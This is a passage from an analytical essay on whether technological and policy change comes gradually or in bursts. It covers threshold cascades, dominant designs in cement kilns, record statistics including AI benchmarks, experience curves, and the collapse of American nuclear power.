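In year 10 the two technologies are equally good in themselves, at 11 points each. But if nobody uses the new one, a firm that switched would lose 4 points, so everyone keeps the old one. In year t, the new technology becomes the better choice only once its share passes 1 − t/20. That threshold is 50% in year 10, 25% in year 15 and 10% in year 18.

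Suppose that a few firms overestimate the new technology and adopt it early. They will probably regret it in year 10, but in year 18, if they make up more than a tenth of the industry, every other firm gains by following them. The result is a threshold cascade, in which each firm changes once enough others have. The new technology's share could stay near zero for more than 15 years and then quickly approach 100%, even though its quality improved at a steady rate. Political scientists use the same idea to explain why some governments fall so quickly.

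The falling threshold is a form of hidden accumulation because it makes a jump easier while the number of users hardly changes. In year 15, either technology could remain standard, depending on which one most firms already used. An ordinary S-shaped curve can occur without two stable states like these.

Loch and Huberman found that the timing of the jump depends on how fast each technology improves and on the system's resistance to switching. Users may adopt the new technology before it matches the old one if resistance is low, but they may wait until long after it has become better if resistance is high.

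Electrification had some of the feedback the model requires. More customers allowed utilities to build larger, cheaper power stations, and wider use of motors gave toolmakers a reason to redesign their machines. But the national share rose smoothly, and factories near hydroelectric plants gained whether or not the rest of the country had electrified. This suggests that the feedback was too weak, or too local, to hold American industry in one state and then tip it into another. Similar districts with equally cheap power that settled on different technologies would be better evidence for two stable states.

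### Computers and AI

David argued that computers, like motors, would raise productivity substantially only after firms reorganized their work. But he warned that the similar adoption rates of the two technologies might be a coincidence and that a productivity boom was not guaranteed. The newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* extends the argument to AI, on the grounds that firms must first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, which can hold productivity down for a while. Damron's 2025 study suggests that shortages of finance and infrastructure could also slow the spread of technology today.

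The argument explains why a useful technology might have little effect at first, but a useless one would have little effect too. Economists can test whether AI's effects are merely delayed by checking, as Fiszbein and colleagues did for electricity, whether the firms with the best access become more productive first.

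## Cement, glass and minicomputers: new designs and the firms that make them

The share of factory power supplied by electric motors rose smoothly, even though a single factory could change its layout all at once. Some industries have also had abrupt changes in the technology they make or use. Anderson and Tushman (1990) argued in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* that these changes follow a regular cycle. They tested this idea on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982), which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of their day.

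The cycle begins with a breakthrough that pushes performance well beyond what the older technology could reach. Different versions of the new technology then compete with each other and with the old one, in what Anderson and Tushman call an era of ferment. Eventually most of the industry adopts one product architecture, the dominant design. Firms improve it in small ways until another breakthrough starts the cycle again.

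Anderson and Tushman tracked the best performance in each industry from year to year, using measures such as a kiln's daily output and a computer's processing speed. They identified breakthroughs as large jumps in performance that came from a new kind of technology. They recognised a dominant design when one configuration, or a narrow range of them, held more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

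Most of their nine hypotheses held. A single standard generally followed a breakthrough, except where patents played a significant part. The breakthrough never became the standard, and the standard performed worse than the best technology available at the time. Sales always peaked after the standard emerged, but most technical progress came earlier, during the eras of ferment.

Anderson and Tushman also expected that when a breakthrough made existing skills obsolete, the contest would last longer and newcomers would set the standard. If it built on those skills, they expected established firms to set the standard. The length of the contest and the type of firm that won did depend on how the breakthrough affected existing skills.

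### One cycle in cement

Cement makers heat limestone and clay until the mixture partly melts into lumps, called clinker, which they then grind to powder. In the 1880s they used static kilns, many of which workers had to load, fire and empty for each batch.

The rotary kiln was a slightly tilted steel cylinder, five to seven feet across and at least 60 feet long. It turned slowly, so that material fed in at the upper end came out as clinker at the lower end. *Preparation And Mixing Of The Raw Materials Part 2*, from an old engineering handbook, dates the first successful American experiments with wet mixtures to about 1888. Work that began at the Atlas Portland Cement Company a year later produced a practical kiln for dry mixtures.

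The older static kilns improved too. A new type called the Schneider became popular in Britain from 1900, according to *Innovation Trends*, a history of British cement kilns. But from the start a rotary kiln made five times as much cement as a batch kiln. By 1912 Britain had fewer than 100 rotary kilns, yet they produced more cement than all its static kilns.

For some years the ordinary rotary kiln was 60 feet long. Then a much-advertised plant installed 150-foot kilns. *Preparation And Mixing Of The Raw Materials Part 3* puts the output of a 60-foot kiln at about 200 barrels a day and a 150-foot kiln's at perhaps 300. Anderson and Tushman count the long kiln as another breakthrough, which starts a new cycle. Later kilns, 158 to 200 feet long, made 1,000 to 1,200 barrels a day.

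By these figures, enlarging rotary kilns eventually raised output per kiln at least as much as the original switch from batch kilns had. Whether most progress came in bursts therefore depends on whether the long kiln counts as a breakthrough, which would place the gain in a new era of ferment, or as a larger version of the same machine, in which case much of the gain came during the period of small improvements.

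Designs that lost to competitors did not always disappear. Dry-process rotary kilns declined in Britain from 1920, but the dry process returned in 1961 with a raw-material preheater that had been introduced in Germany eight years earlier. Static kilns had a small revival in the 1950s. In this respect, the history of kilns looks more like branching than one design turning into the next.

Later improvements did not spread automatically either. Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, studied the adoption of a fuel-saving kiln, the precalciner, between 1953 and 2013. Cement makers were more likely to adopt it if it would save them a lot on fuel, but less likely if they had many competitors nearby. Competition may have left each firm with too few sales to recover the cost of a new kiln. An old design can last even when firms know of a better one, because replacing it would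 not be profitable.

### Does the standard explain the calm?

Anderson and Tushman identify a dominant design by its market share, so performance could in principle have kept improving just as quickly after one emerged. This mostly avoids the circularity of identifying a dominant design by the calm in an industry and then using the design to explain that calm.

But the rule builds in some stability. It excludes a design that led for three years before a rival overtook it, and nobody can tell that a new leader is dominant until four years have passed. The selection of breakthroughs is a bigger problem, because Anderson and Tushman chose them for their large jumps in performance. If those jumps count towards the eras of ferment, it is unsurprising that most progress falls there.

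Two more results are less informative than they sound. In a growing market, sales tend to peak late whether or not the industry has a standard. And the finding that a breakthrough never becomes the standard depends on how narrowly one defines a design. The first rotary kilns did not become the standard, but rotary kilns as a class did replace static kilns.

Researchers can compare the products themselves instead of relying on sales. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) looks at how the technical features of aircraft varied together. In two successive product cycles, a leading design appeared, other manufacturers adopted its way of scaling an aircraft up or down, and designs across the industry became more alike. This is better evidence that a dominant design can organise later work. Firms also stretched the same basic design in different directions for different customers,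 which shows that a standard leaves room for variety.

A leading design is still easiest to recognise in hindsight. *Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks* (2024) tries to predict which products contain technologies that will later become dominant. If such forecasts succeed, they will test the theory more strongly than any account written after the leading design is known.

### Do firms change all at once?

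A cement maker could install a longer kiln and keep its managers, its customers and its way of organising work. Evidence about designs is therefore little help in judging whether firms change in bursts. In *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, Romanelli and Tushman (1994) tested whether firms change this way, using the histories of American minicomputer producers.

Romanelli and Tushman tracked each firm's strategy, its structure and the distribution of power among its managers. They counted a firm as transformed if all three changed substantially. They called the transformation revolutionary if the changes came within two years of each other, and non-revolutionary if they took longer.

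A large majority of the transformations were revolutionary. Small changes in strategy, structure and power did not add up to a transformation. Major changes in a firm's environment and the arrival of a new chief executive both made transformation more likely.

The result depends partly on the length of the window, because unrelated changes sometimes happen close together. Suppose that strategy, structure and power each change once in ten years, at times that have nothing to do with each other. The probability that all three changes fall within some period of w years is

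3(w/10)² − 2(w/10)³

This comes to about 3% for a window of one year, 10% for two years, 35% for four and 50% for five. Chance alone would seldom produce a revolution under the two-year rule but often would under a five-year rule. A one-year rule, however, would miss a reorganisation that took 18 months. Firms that change more often than once a decade will produce more coincidences, whatever the window.

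The three areas are likely to change together, because a new chief executive often brings in new senior managers, which alters the distribution of power, and a new strategy may require a new structure. The link between new chief executives and transformations may therefore come partly from how Romanelli and Tushman defined a transformation.

Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies, which own or control banks, from 1975 to 1995. Banking was less turbulent than the minicomputer industry, and both revolutionary and non-revolutionary transformations were common. The earlier result may therefore be more true of young computer firms than of firms in general.

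The bank study also casts doubt on the idea that pressure builds up inside a firm until it is forced to change, at least if poor results are the source of that pressure. Wischnevsky and Damanpour found that a severe decline in performance made revolutionary change less likely, perhaps because a bank in trouble has little money to spend on reorganising. Such change was more likely after major shifts in regulation or when a new top executive came from outside the company. It had no significant effect on the bank's later performance.

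In both studies the whole firm changes, and no older version survives alongside the new one. Even the clearest revolutions among the minicomputer producers therefore fit a punctuated pattern but lack the branching in the 1972 theory.

### Firms that keep changing

The two-year rule identifies bursts of change but doesn't establish that firms change little in between. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, argued that firms in fast-moving industries may have no quiet periods. They cite Hewlett-Packard, which moved from making instruments to computers through a rapid succession of new products, without an abrupt break.

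Their own evidence came from a study of nine computer businesses between 1993 and 1995. They compared the three that managed product development best with three that managed it poorly, and gave all six false names. At the successful businesses, an average of more than 90% of projects were on schedule and on time to market.

Those businesses replaced their products at regular intervals. Titan began a new round of projects every 18 months and Midas every 24 months. Midas once broke its schedule to release an extra product against a competitor, which delayed its main product and confused its sales staff. The less successful businesses had no such schedule. At Saturn, two projects had been running for 15 years because managers had no formal way to stop them.

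The successful managers also set clear priorities and responsibilities but left engineers almost complete freedom over design. They prepared for the future with low-cost experiments, such as trial products and alliances with other firms. Brown and Eisenhardt concluded that the resulting change was neither incremental nor radical. In their view, it did not fit the punctuated equilibrium model or the lasting "deep structure" that Connie Gersick assumes in her general theory.

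This is good evidence that a firm can renew its products constantly without falling into disorder. It is weaker evidence against Romanelli and Tushman, who measured strategy, structure and power over much longer periods. A firm could release new products every 18 months for a decade under the same managers and then go through an upheaval. Cruising, one of the three successes, was in a turnaround when the study began, and Romanelli and Tushman might well have coded that turnaround as a revolution.

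Brown and Eisenhardt also chose the computer industry because it changed quickly, so their six businesses can't show how common continuous change is elsewhere. But these businesses do show that organisations can avoid long quiet periods. The bank study supports this, since many banks transformed themselves without a revolution.

### Steps or an S-shaped curve?

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance moved in irregular steps, with little improvement between them. Managers often expect a technology's performance, like its use, to follow a single S-shaped curve, because engineers must first solve early problems and eventually run into the technology's limits. A manager who expects this curve could mistake a plateau for the technology's limit and abandon the technology too early.

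*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, using 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. The model estimates how large the next improvement will be and when it will arrive. In tests on the most recent five years of data, it predicted performance better than the usual S-shaped curves.

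Some of the steps come from the way Sood and colleagues measured performance. They recorded only the best product on sale each year, so the line stays flat until somebody launches a better one. Suppose engineers improve a battery by 1% a month but the company releases a new model only every three years. The engineers' progress is smooth, but each new model is 43% better than the last. Sood and colleagues also counted any improvement as a step, however small, so a step in their data is not necessarily a burst.

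Their treatment of missing records exaggerates the flat periods further. When they had no record for a year, they filled it in if a later source confirmed that performance had not changed, and left it out if performance had changed. About a tenth of the original 901 years of data dropped out, and those years are more likely than the others to have contained an improvement.

Even so, these choices alone probably don't explain the steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) applied a different measure, which ignores small gains, to electronic components and found that 77.8% of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year.

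Technologies with longer average waits also tended to have larger steps. One possible explanation is hidden accumulation, in which firms keep improving a technology in the laboratory and then release the gains together. Another is that some technologies are harder to improve, and only large advances are worth bringing to market. Dated records of prototypes could distinguish between the two explanations by showing whether performance was already rising before the new product went on sale.

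## Performance records, from superconductors to AI benchmarks

Researchers usually publish laboratory records soon after setting them, so product launches distort the dates of these records less than those of goods on sale. Some laboratory records still move in steps. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists have tried for more than a century to raise that temperature. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) starts with mercury, found in 1911 to superconduct at 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). Slides from the National Academies list records of 23.2 K in 1973, 93 K in 1987 and 133 K in 1993.

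The record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure stood at 133 K for more than 30 years, according to Cold Facts' *Scientists break 30 year superconductivity record at normal pressure* (2026). Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues then reached 151 K with the same compound, as they report in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026). The compound had already reached 164 K under very high pressure in 1993, and their method preserves a high-pressure form of it after the pressure is removed. Dumé reports in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (2026) that this form lasts at least three days at 77 K.

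Every series of records looks punctuated, including this one, because a record can only stay the same or jump. To learn anything from the steps, we need to know how many to expect by chance.

### How many records would chance produce?

Suppose that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so that nobody learns anything. After n attempts, each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is

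1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

If each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, 1,000 attempts produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce only 14.4. There is a 50% chance that the last 500 of the 1,000 attempts set no record. Long periods without a record can therefore occur without any resistance to change.

At the other extreme, each attempt builds on the current best and has a constant chance of beating it. If that chance is 1%, 1,000 attempts will produce about 10 records, and a million will produce about 10,000.

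### 6.8 million attempts

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) compared these two baselines with records in nine fields. Each task had a clear score, such as the fit between a protein model and the experimental data, or speed on a Formula 1 circuit.

| Field | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
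| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science contests (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science contests (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Laboratory experiments in wheel-building | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

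Three regularities appeared in all nine fields. The waits between records had a fat-tailed distribution, in which very long waits are far more common than in a bell-shaped curve. The probability of a wait of w attempts fell roughly as w^−γ, with γ between 2 and 3. If γ is 2, a wait ten times as long is still one hundredth as likely.

The number of records also grew faster than ln n, the growth expected from independent draws, so people were evidently learning from earlier attempts. But it grew more slowly than n, because new records became harder to set.

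Finally, the more attempts had passed since the last record on a task, the more attempts the next one tended to take. If pressure built up during the quiet period and made a jump increasingly likely, one would expect the opposite.

But differences between tasks could produce the same correlation. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of setting a record on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest. Within a single task, past waits don't affect future ones. But a task with no record in its last 50 attempts is almost certainly one of those with a 1% chance, so its next wait will probably be long too. Such differences would also help explain why Yin and Wang found that the number of records varied much more between tasks than expected for independent events. Following individual tasks over time could show how much of the correlation remains within each task.

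The evidence is also stronger in some fields than in others. The average AI benchmark had only 27 attempts, very few for studying rare long waits. Kaggle supplied about 85% of all the attempts. For superconductors, each task is a family of chemically related materials, which means many of the records are not world records like those of 1987 and 1993. Any improvement counts as a record, however small, so these regularities concern how often records fall, not how much performance improves each time.

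Yin and Wang count time in attempts, not years, which can affect whether records seem to become rarer. If the number of attempts doubles every year, even independent draws produce a steady average of about 0.69 records a year indefinitely, although records become ever rarer per attempt. The word "universal" in the title calls for some caution, since Yin and Wang studied no institutions or living species.

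### Resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain the regularities with a model in which a solution has very many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. An innovator can make a radical reset, which draws new scores for all components at once. Or the innovator can refine the best existing solution by redrawing one component's score until it improves, then moving on to the next.

The rate at which records accumulate comes mostly from refinement. A component's old score and w new tries are w + 1 draws from the same distribution. The chance that the old score is still the best is therefore 1/(w + 1). Averaging over waits of up to n attempts gives a mean wait of about ln n, so the number of records grows in proportion to

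n/ln n

As the number of attempts rises from 1,000 to a million, this quantity grows 500-fold. The number of records would about double with independent draws and grow 1,000-fold with a constant chance of success, so the model is much closer to constant success. Many other formulas, such as the square root of n, also fall between these two baselines, so finding intermediate growth is a weak test of this model.

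The model also reproduces the link between past and future waits. After w failed tries at a component, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(w + 2), which is 10% after 8 failures and 1% after 98. The failures indicate that the component was probably good to begin with, but they don't make it harder to improve. Nothing accumulates during the wait, much as in the saddle-point model of bacterial evolution.

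Yin and Wang emphasise the interplay of resets and refinements, but the resets do less of the work. If p is the share of attempts that are refinements, the number of records grows as

p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

For large n the first term dominates whenever p is above zero, even if p is 1 and nobody makes a reset. Resets mainly make the longest waits rarer. We therefore can't conclude from the growth in records that technology needs radical breakthroughs, which start every cycle in the theory of dominant designs. Innovators in the model also never abandon a component that is hard to improve. Real engineers do, which should shorten some of the long waits.

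### Contests where everyone can see the leader

If most records come from refining the best existing solution, hiding that solution should slow progress. Yin and Wang tested this using the 19 contests on hard computing problems. In the earlier contests, participants could see each other's entries from the start, while in later ones the organisers hid all entries for the first two days. Participants set about 2.3 times as many records in open periods as in closed periods of the same length.

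The later contests may have differed in other ways, but records also became more frequent within a single contest once the entries became visible. Records normally become rarer as attempts accumulate, so this is good evidence that openness helped. Part of the increase may have been temporary, because participants could suddenly combine two days of each other's hidden work. Copying the leader and changing one detail is also an easier way to set a record, so 2.3 times as many records need not mean 2.3 times as much improvement.

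In closed data science contests, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it would with independent draws. This fits the idea that access to the best solution gives a lasting advantage. Record holders are probably also better at the task, which would widen the gap.

### Electronic components, year by year

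M'Hamdi and Jeong measured time in calendar years instead. They combined the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1.74 million records of electronic components, and examined 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that about 1% of the listed parts reached or exceeded. They carried the best level forward until a later year's level surpassed it. They counted an increase of more than about 26% as an advance, and grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode.

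Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first gain accounted for 79.3% of the window's total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Rare advances scattered at random would also produce mostly single-year episodes, so both figures are weaker evidence for sudden change than they seem. A wider sample of 204 capabilities had 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last only one year. The actual share is lower, at 77.8%, so advances may have clustered slightly in consecutive years. But the 29 capabilities may have advanced more often than the wider sample, and an independent 22% chance each year would produce almost exactly the observed share.

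The threshold also excludes slow, steady progress. A capability that improved by 20% every year would be more than 15 times better after 15 years without ever registering an advance, while one that grew by 30% every year would count as one long episode. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried other thresholds, from about 12% to a doubling, and the share of single-year episodes stayed between 72.4% and 82.8%. But even the lowest threshold would miss steady growth of 12% a year, which makes a component almost ten times better in 20 years.

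The 79.3% figure has a similar bias, because every window begins with a large gain, while the next two years can bring a gain of any size or none. M'Hamdi and Jeong also left out years with fewer than 40 usable records, so a gain that built up over several missing years can appear as a single jump. They acknowledge that carrying the best level forward itself creates steps, and that a comparison with smooth progress is still needed. Some of the capabilities they studied, including memory clock speed, improved more gradually.

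They also tested whether market data could predict advances. They compared a forecasting model that used only the history of each capability with one that added 20 indicators, such as the number of manufacturers near the top, turnover among them and the gap between the leader and its closest rival. The extra data made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. In one group of cases, the larger model gave advances an average probability of about 35%, but they occurred only 10% of the time.

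If competition visibly intensified before each advance, these indicators should have helped predict the advances. Their failure is only weak evidence against such a build-up, because the models were trained on few advances and the catalogues contain no prices, sales or laboratory results. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found no reliable sign that an advance became more likely the longer it had been since the last one.

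### Costs that fall for decades

The costs of many technologies have fallen quite smoothly. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production, instead relates cost to experience:

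c = a × y^−α

Here c is the cost of one unit, y is the total number produced so far, and a and α are constants. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If α is 0.32, a typical value, the cut is about 20%.

When production grows exponentially, total production doubles at regular intervals, so Wright's law and Moore's law give the same curve. That makes it hard to tell whether experience or time drives the improvement. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's.

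Solar panels are the standard example. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the inflation-adjusted price of one watt of capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that the cost of panels has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990.

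Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on 53 technologies by pretending not to know the later data and forecasting it. Their model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. It is a yearly version of the model that palaeontologists use for directional change in fossils. A version in which neighbouring shocks were correlated matched the size of the forecast errors well. Trends did sometimes change abruptly, but not so often, or by so much, that forecasting became useless.

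A trend like this can be irregular from year to year and still look smooth over decades. Suppose costs fall by 10% a year on average and the typical yearly shock is 15%. In any one year the shock is usually larger than the trend. But shocks partly cancel out, so after 25 years the trend's cumulative effect is more than three times as large as theirs.

Prices do not always decline smoothly. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no clear trend, which looks more like stasis. Sood and colleagues, who favour a model in which performance improves in steps separated by waits, found that Moore's law did not hold for every technology even within a single market. They disagree with Farmer and Lafond partly because they tracked the best performance on sale, while Farmer and Lafond tracked costs, which can change a little every year.

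### How many steps make a smooth line

A technology can also improve in steps at the level of its parts and smoothly as a whole. Suppose a machine has 100 parts of equal cost, and each part has a 10% chance every year of a redesign that halves its cost. The cost of a single part stays flat for ten years on average and then drops by half. But about ten parts improve in a typical year, so the cost of the machine falls by about 5%. In most years, between 7 and 13 parts improve and the machine's cost falls by between 3.5% and 6.5%.

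Now suppose that one part makes up 80% of the cost, but the parts change in the same way as before. The machine's total cost barely changes for years and then falls by 40% when that part improves.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked this out in a model where parts also affect each other. An engineer picks a part at random and draws new costs for it and for every part that depends on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls. If each choice involves d parts, the average cost eventually follows Wright's law with

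α = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. When γd is 3, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, the typical figure in real industries. A larger d slows improvement because a change that makes one part cheaper is more likely to make another more expensive.

In simulations, costs fell steadily when the remaining cost was spread across several slow-improving parts. When a single bottleneck dominated, the same rules produced long periods of flat costs broken by large drops. McNerney and colleagues compared this irregular progress to punctuated equilibria, although it involves no branching. They proposed testing the model by comparing the designs of real products with their cost histories. The model offers a possible explanation for both patterns, but simulations can't show that it applies to any particular industry.

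Wind power shows how a smooth trend can slow when some of its components stop improving. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and the price of wind electricity is forecast to level off. In solar power, by contrast, panels and the other costs of a project have fallen at similar rates.

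The same arithmetic applies to averages across tasks. The record on one AI benchmark may stand for months and then jump, but an index of dozens of benchmarks will usually rise more smoothly, because the jumps come at different times. A smooth index is therefore poor evidence that individual abilities improve smoothly. If one new model improved on most of the benchmarks at once, the index would jump too.

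### Jumps far ahead of trend

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps too large to fit such trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five and was 95 years ahead of trend.

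Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than 100 years. Many of the trends before these jumps were too unclear to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years from a clear trend, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the 93 K superconductor of 1987. On average, these large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, and smaller or less clear jumps accounted for some of the rest.

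The true frequency of large jumps is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for them. It started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have changed discontinuously, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Even so, several trends on the list had no jump of more than ten years, including the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the energy of particle accelerators. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

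The size of a jump also depends on the trend one expects to continue. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and by that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Measuring jumps in years makes them look largest where earlier progress was slowest. The superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead mainly because the record had been rising by only 0.41 K a year.

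Some of the jumps followed visible progress. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that aeroplanes had been flying faster and farther since 1903, but their speed could not count towards this record until one could cross without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. This is a good example of hidden accumulation because people could measure the range and speed of aeroplanes long before the record changed.

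Long-range missiles were similar. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone tracking the range of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump in speed.

The superconductor record contained no such warning. Before 1986, physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. The new materials were ceramics, not the metal alloys physicists had been improving.

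## American nuclear power policy and public budgets

Unlike the 1987 superconductor record, the collapse of American support for nuclear power had warning signs. They appeared long before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is often blamed for the collapse. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power as a central example in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the book that applied punctuated equilibrium to public policy. Later tests of their theory have relied heavily on government budgets, which let researchers compare thousands of changes at once.

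### How a closed group lost control

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) wrote that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later the public saw it as dangerous.

Their explanation depends on a policy's image, which is how people understand and discuss it, and its venue, which is the body with authority to decide, such as an agency, committee or court. A small group of officials, legislators and firms can hold a "policy monopoly" as long as its members agree on the image and keep everyone else out. Cairney (2011) explains in a textbook chapter, *Punctuated Equilibrium*, that the group benefits if an issue seems technical, dull or already solved, because few outsiders will then want to get involved. Senior politicians can deal with only a few issues at a time and leave the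 rest to specialists.

In nuclear power, the specialists were the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (1982), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the committee as dominating the programme from 1947 until the mid-1970s, with many basic decisions made behind closed doors. The Commission had to both regulate and promote nuclear power. It gave most of its attention to promotion and to nuclear weapons, according to a history available from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation. Manufacturers also promoted nuclear power by selling early plants at fixed prices and absorbing the extra costs. Between 1965 and 1973, utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year.

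Critics who failed to persuade this group could take their case to a different venue. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had to do much more thorough environmental assessments of the plants it licensed. In 1974 Congress voted to break up the Commission, and three years later it abolished the Joint Committee. California barred new reactors in 1976 until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

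In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, such defeats reinforce one another. Bad press gives more courts, states and committees a reason to intervene, and their interventions lead to more bad press, so a monopoly that has lasted for decades can break down in a few years. They called this "subsystem collapse" in a 1991 article. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* quotes them defining it as a change that lets interests unsympathetic to an industry into policymaking "in critical ways". They add that there are degrees of collapse, which makes the idea realistic but harder to test, since almost any loss of control could count as a partial collapse.

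Baumgartner and Jones dated the changes by coding magazine articles listed in the *Readers' Guide*, coverage in the *New York Times* and records of congressional hearings, and by collecting data on regulation and share prices. The tone of the articles indicates when nuclear power's image worsened, and the hearings indicate when more committees became involved. The order of events matters because, if reactor orders had fallen before coverage turned negative, journalists would have been describing a decline they had not helped to cause.

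### The decline before Three Mile Island

Orders for new reactors peaked at 41 in 1973, then fell to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Almost all of this fall came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. In *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, Koomey (2013) summarizes an article written with Nate Hultman that found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 also came before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

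Public criticism started even earlier. In March 1971, The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, described growing criticism of the Atomic Energy Commission under the headline *U.S. Agency Under Fire*. One article can't establish a trend in press tone, but it shows that the criticism had reached foreign newspapers two years before orders peaked. The 1971 court ruling also came while the industry was still expanding. Opposition was therefore building up before it was visible in the number of orders, a hidden accumulation that an observer could have measured at the time.

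The fall in reactor orders began before the accident, so the accident was not the original cause. This does not establish that nuclear power's worsening image caused the fall. *Time* gives economic reasons for it. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, and the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter regulation. Average construction time had also risen, from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, Koomey similarly argues that costs were already rising rapidly and that the accident may only have accelerated existing trends.

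Of these causes, tighter regulation fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory best, because courts and new regulators could impose it. Slower growth in demand would have reduced orders even if the public had still supported nuclear power. By about 2000, France had cancelled only two plants and was getting more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power, while the American share had never exceeded 20%. This suggests that politics made a difference, but France also had more reason to persist because it had little oil or gas.

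The choice of measure matters here as much as it did for bacteria and factories, because the punctuation appears in plant orders but not in electricity output. Orders collapsed in six years, but nuclear power's share of American electricity kept rising, from about 12% around the time of the accident to nearly 20% by the end of the century, as utilities finished plants they had already ordered.

Nuclear power was one of eight issues that Baumgartner and Jones studied, along with pesticides, smoking, car safety, air transport, urban affairs, drug and alcohol abuse, and child abuse. They followed the issues over 50 to 80 years, far longer than most case studies do. But they described their book as about how powerful economic interests can be defeated, so several of the issues were bound to include a dramatic reversal. The eight histories can show how a reversal works, but not how often policies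 change this way, for the same reason that *Metrarabdotos* could not show how often fossil species stay the same.

### Why budgets should change in tiny steps and huge leaps

An older theory of budgeting, incrementalism, holds that officials start from last year's figure and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that changes made this way should follow a normal curve, because each change is the sum of many independent influences that push a programme's budget up or down, and such sums tend to be normally distributed. Moderate changes should then be fairly common, and enormous ones almost unknown.

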